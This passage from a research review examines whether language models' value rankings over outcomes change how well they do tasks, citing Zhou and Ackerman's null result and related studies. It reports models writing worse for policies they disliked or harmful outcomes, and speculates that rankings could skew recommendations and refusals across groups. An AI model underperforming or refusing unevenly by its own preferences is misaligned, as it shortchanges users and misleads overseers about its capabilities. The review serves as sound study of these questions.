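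Three other language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes. They could declare a tie, and a majority vote settled each pair. There were 8,400 pairs, 75 for each combination of model, task and domain. The judges picked a winner in 3,865 of them, and the win rates leave out the ties. If a model works harder for outcomes it prefers, the text written for the high-utility outcome should win more than half the time.

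Zhou and Ackerman also ran contrasts to check that the models could change the quality of their work and that the judges would notice. Some prompts ended with a plea for maximum effort, some told the model that it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled", and some offered a harmful outcome. The table shows how often the text written for the first prompt of each contrast won.

| Contrast | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
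|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 51.2% runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is consistent with no effect. The preferred outcome gave a reliable advantage in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort did so in 25. Even at the top of the interval, the preferred outcome's effect in log-odds would be about an eighth of the plea's.

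Several simpler explanations don't fit the data:

- **The outcomes were too similar.** A larger gap in utility did not reliably raise the win rate. Each extra unit multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but Ackerman reports that this came entirely from policies, where models seem to have written worse for policies they disliked.
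- **The models were already doing their best.** The plea for effort improved on a prompt that offered funding for a children's hospital. High-utility outcomes did not, winning 48.6% of the time against the same prompt.
- **The models had no chance to think about the outcome.** Letting them reason before writing the essays made no difference.
- **The models ignored or disbelieved the prize.** Harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did lower the quality. Ackerman adds that the models' written reasoning rarely showed any suspicion that the scenario was fake.

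A weakness of the design is that most of the low-utility outcomes were still good. In three of the four domains, every outcome saved somebody or something, and the fitted scale has no natural zero to separate good outcomes from bad ones. A model that tried hard for any good cause would produce the same null result.

Harmful outcomes might then lower quality because they fall below some zero point on the scale, or because training has taught the models a separate rule against helping with harm. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and did not place them on the fitted scales. If they had placed these outcomes on the scales, they could have checked whether quality falls gradually with utility, which would favor a scale, or drops only when an outcome counts as harmful, which would favor a rule.

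### A study that did find a link

*Motivation in Large Language Models* seems to contradict this null result. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate conversation, and chosen tasks had ratings about 12 points higher than rejected ones. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, as judged by another language model. The correlation was 0.33 for ratings given before the task and 0.41 for ratings given after it.

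These correlations compare different tasks, however, and a model may rate a task low because it expects to do it badly. One low-rated task was counting from 1 to 1 billion. Comparing the same task with and without an incentive avoids this problem and gives results much like Zhou and Ackerman's. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the ratings and made models more likely to choose the task, but prompts meant to motivate them did not consistently improve the work. Describing the task as meaningless made the work shorter and worse. In both studies, it was easier to lower the quality of a model's work with a discouraging description than to raise it with a reward.

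### Two readings of the gap

The gap between preferences and effort could arise because the scale affects how the model evaluates things but not how well it writes an essay. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual ways of measuring preferences do not find desires that motivate behavior. This comes close to the stronger view that the ranking affects only the model's answers when someone asks it to compare outcomes. That view is too strong, because the free answers, the donation advice and perhaps the refusals show that the ranking extends beyond forced choices. But the free answers and the advice still ask the model to evaluate something, so they don't show that the scale affects anything other than evaluation.

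The other reading is that the scale is real but doesn't affect effort. Developers train assistants to do every task well, and a response normally earns the same reward whoever benefits from it, so training gives a model no reason to write better essays for elephants than for cockroaches. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that training for helpfulness may drown out preferences when a task involves helping a user. A surgeon, too, can like some patients more than others and operate on all of them with equal care. A request for effort, an assigned role and a harmful purpose did change the quality of the models' work, and developers train models to respond to all three.

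If the second reading is right, the scale should still matter where training leaves the decision open, such as how to divide resources between conflicting goals. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studied such decisions by having models play three games, in which players respectively contribute to a common good, try to avert a shared risk, and draw on a limited resource. The researchers estimated how much weight a model put on its own payoff, the other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They allowed for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating earlier moves and occasional random choices, so that mistakes would not be mistaken for values. They also estimated the same weights from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks.

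The questionnaire weights did not consistently predict how the language models played, but behavioral models fitted to one game did help predict play in the others. So something the questionnaires didn't measure carried over between decisions, which doesn't fully fit either reading. However, Abels and colleagues had given the language models personas with specified priorities, so the consistency between games may come from those personas and not from values the models have without them.

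Neither reading shows whether the model has a shared value scale, because the quality of an essay is not a choice between options. The null result would occur whether the model had a scale that didn't affect its effort or followed local heuristics. A positive result would not have shown a shared scale either, because Zhou and Ackerman fitted a separate scale for each domain and always compared outcomes within a domain. Testing whether one scale affects effort would require fitting lives, animals and policies together, then offering prizes from different domains that the scale ranks far apart.

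Zhou and Ackerman also conclude that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for effort on writing tasks, and they note that they did not test the latest frontier models. But a model can treat people unequally without working harder for the groups it favors, if its ranking leads it to recommend them more often and refuse fewer requests that involve them.
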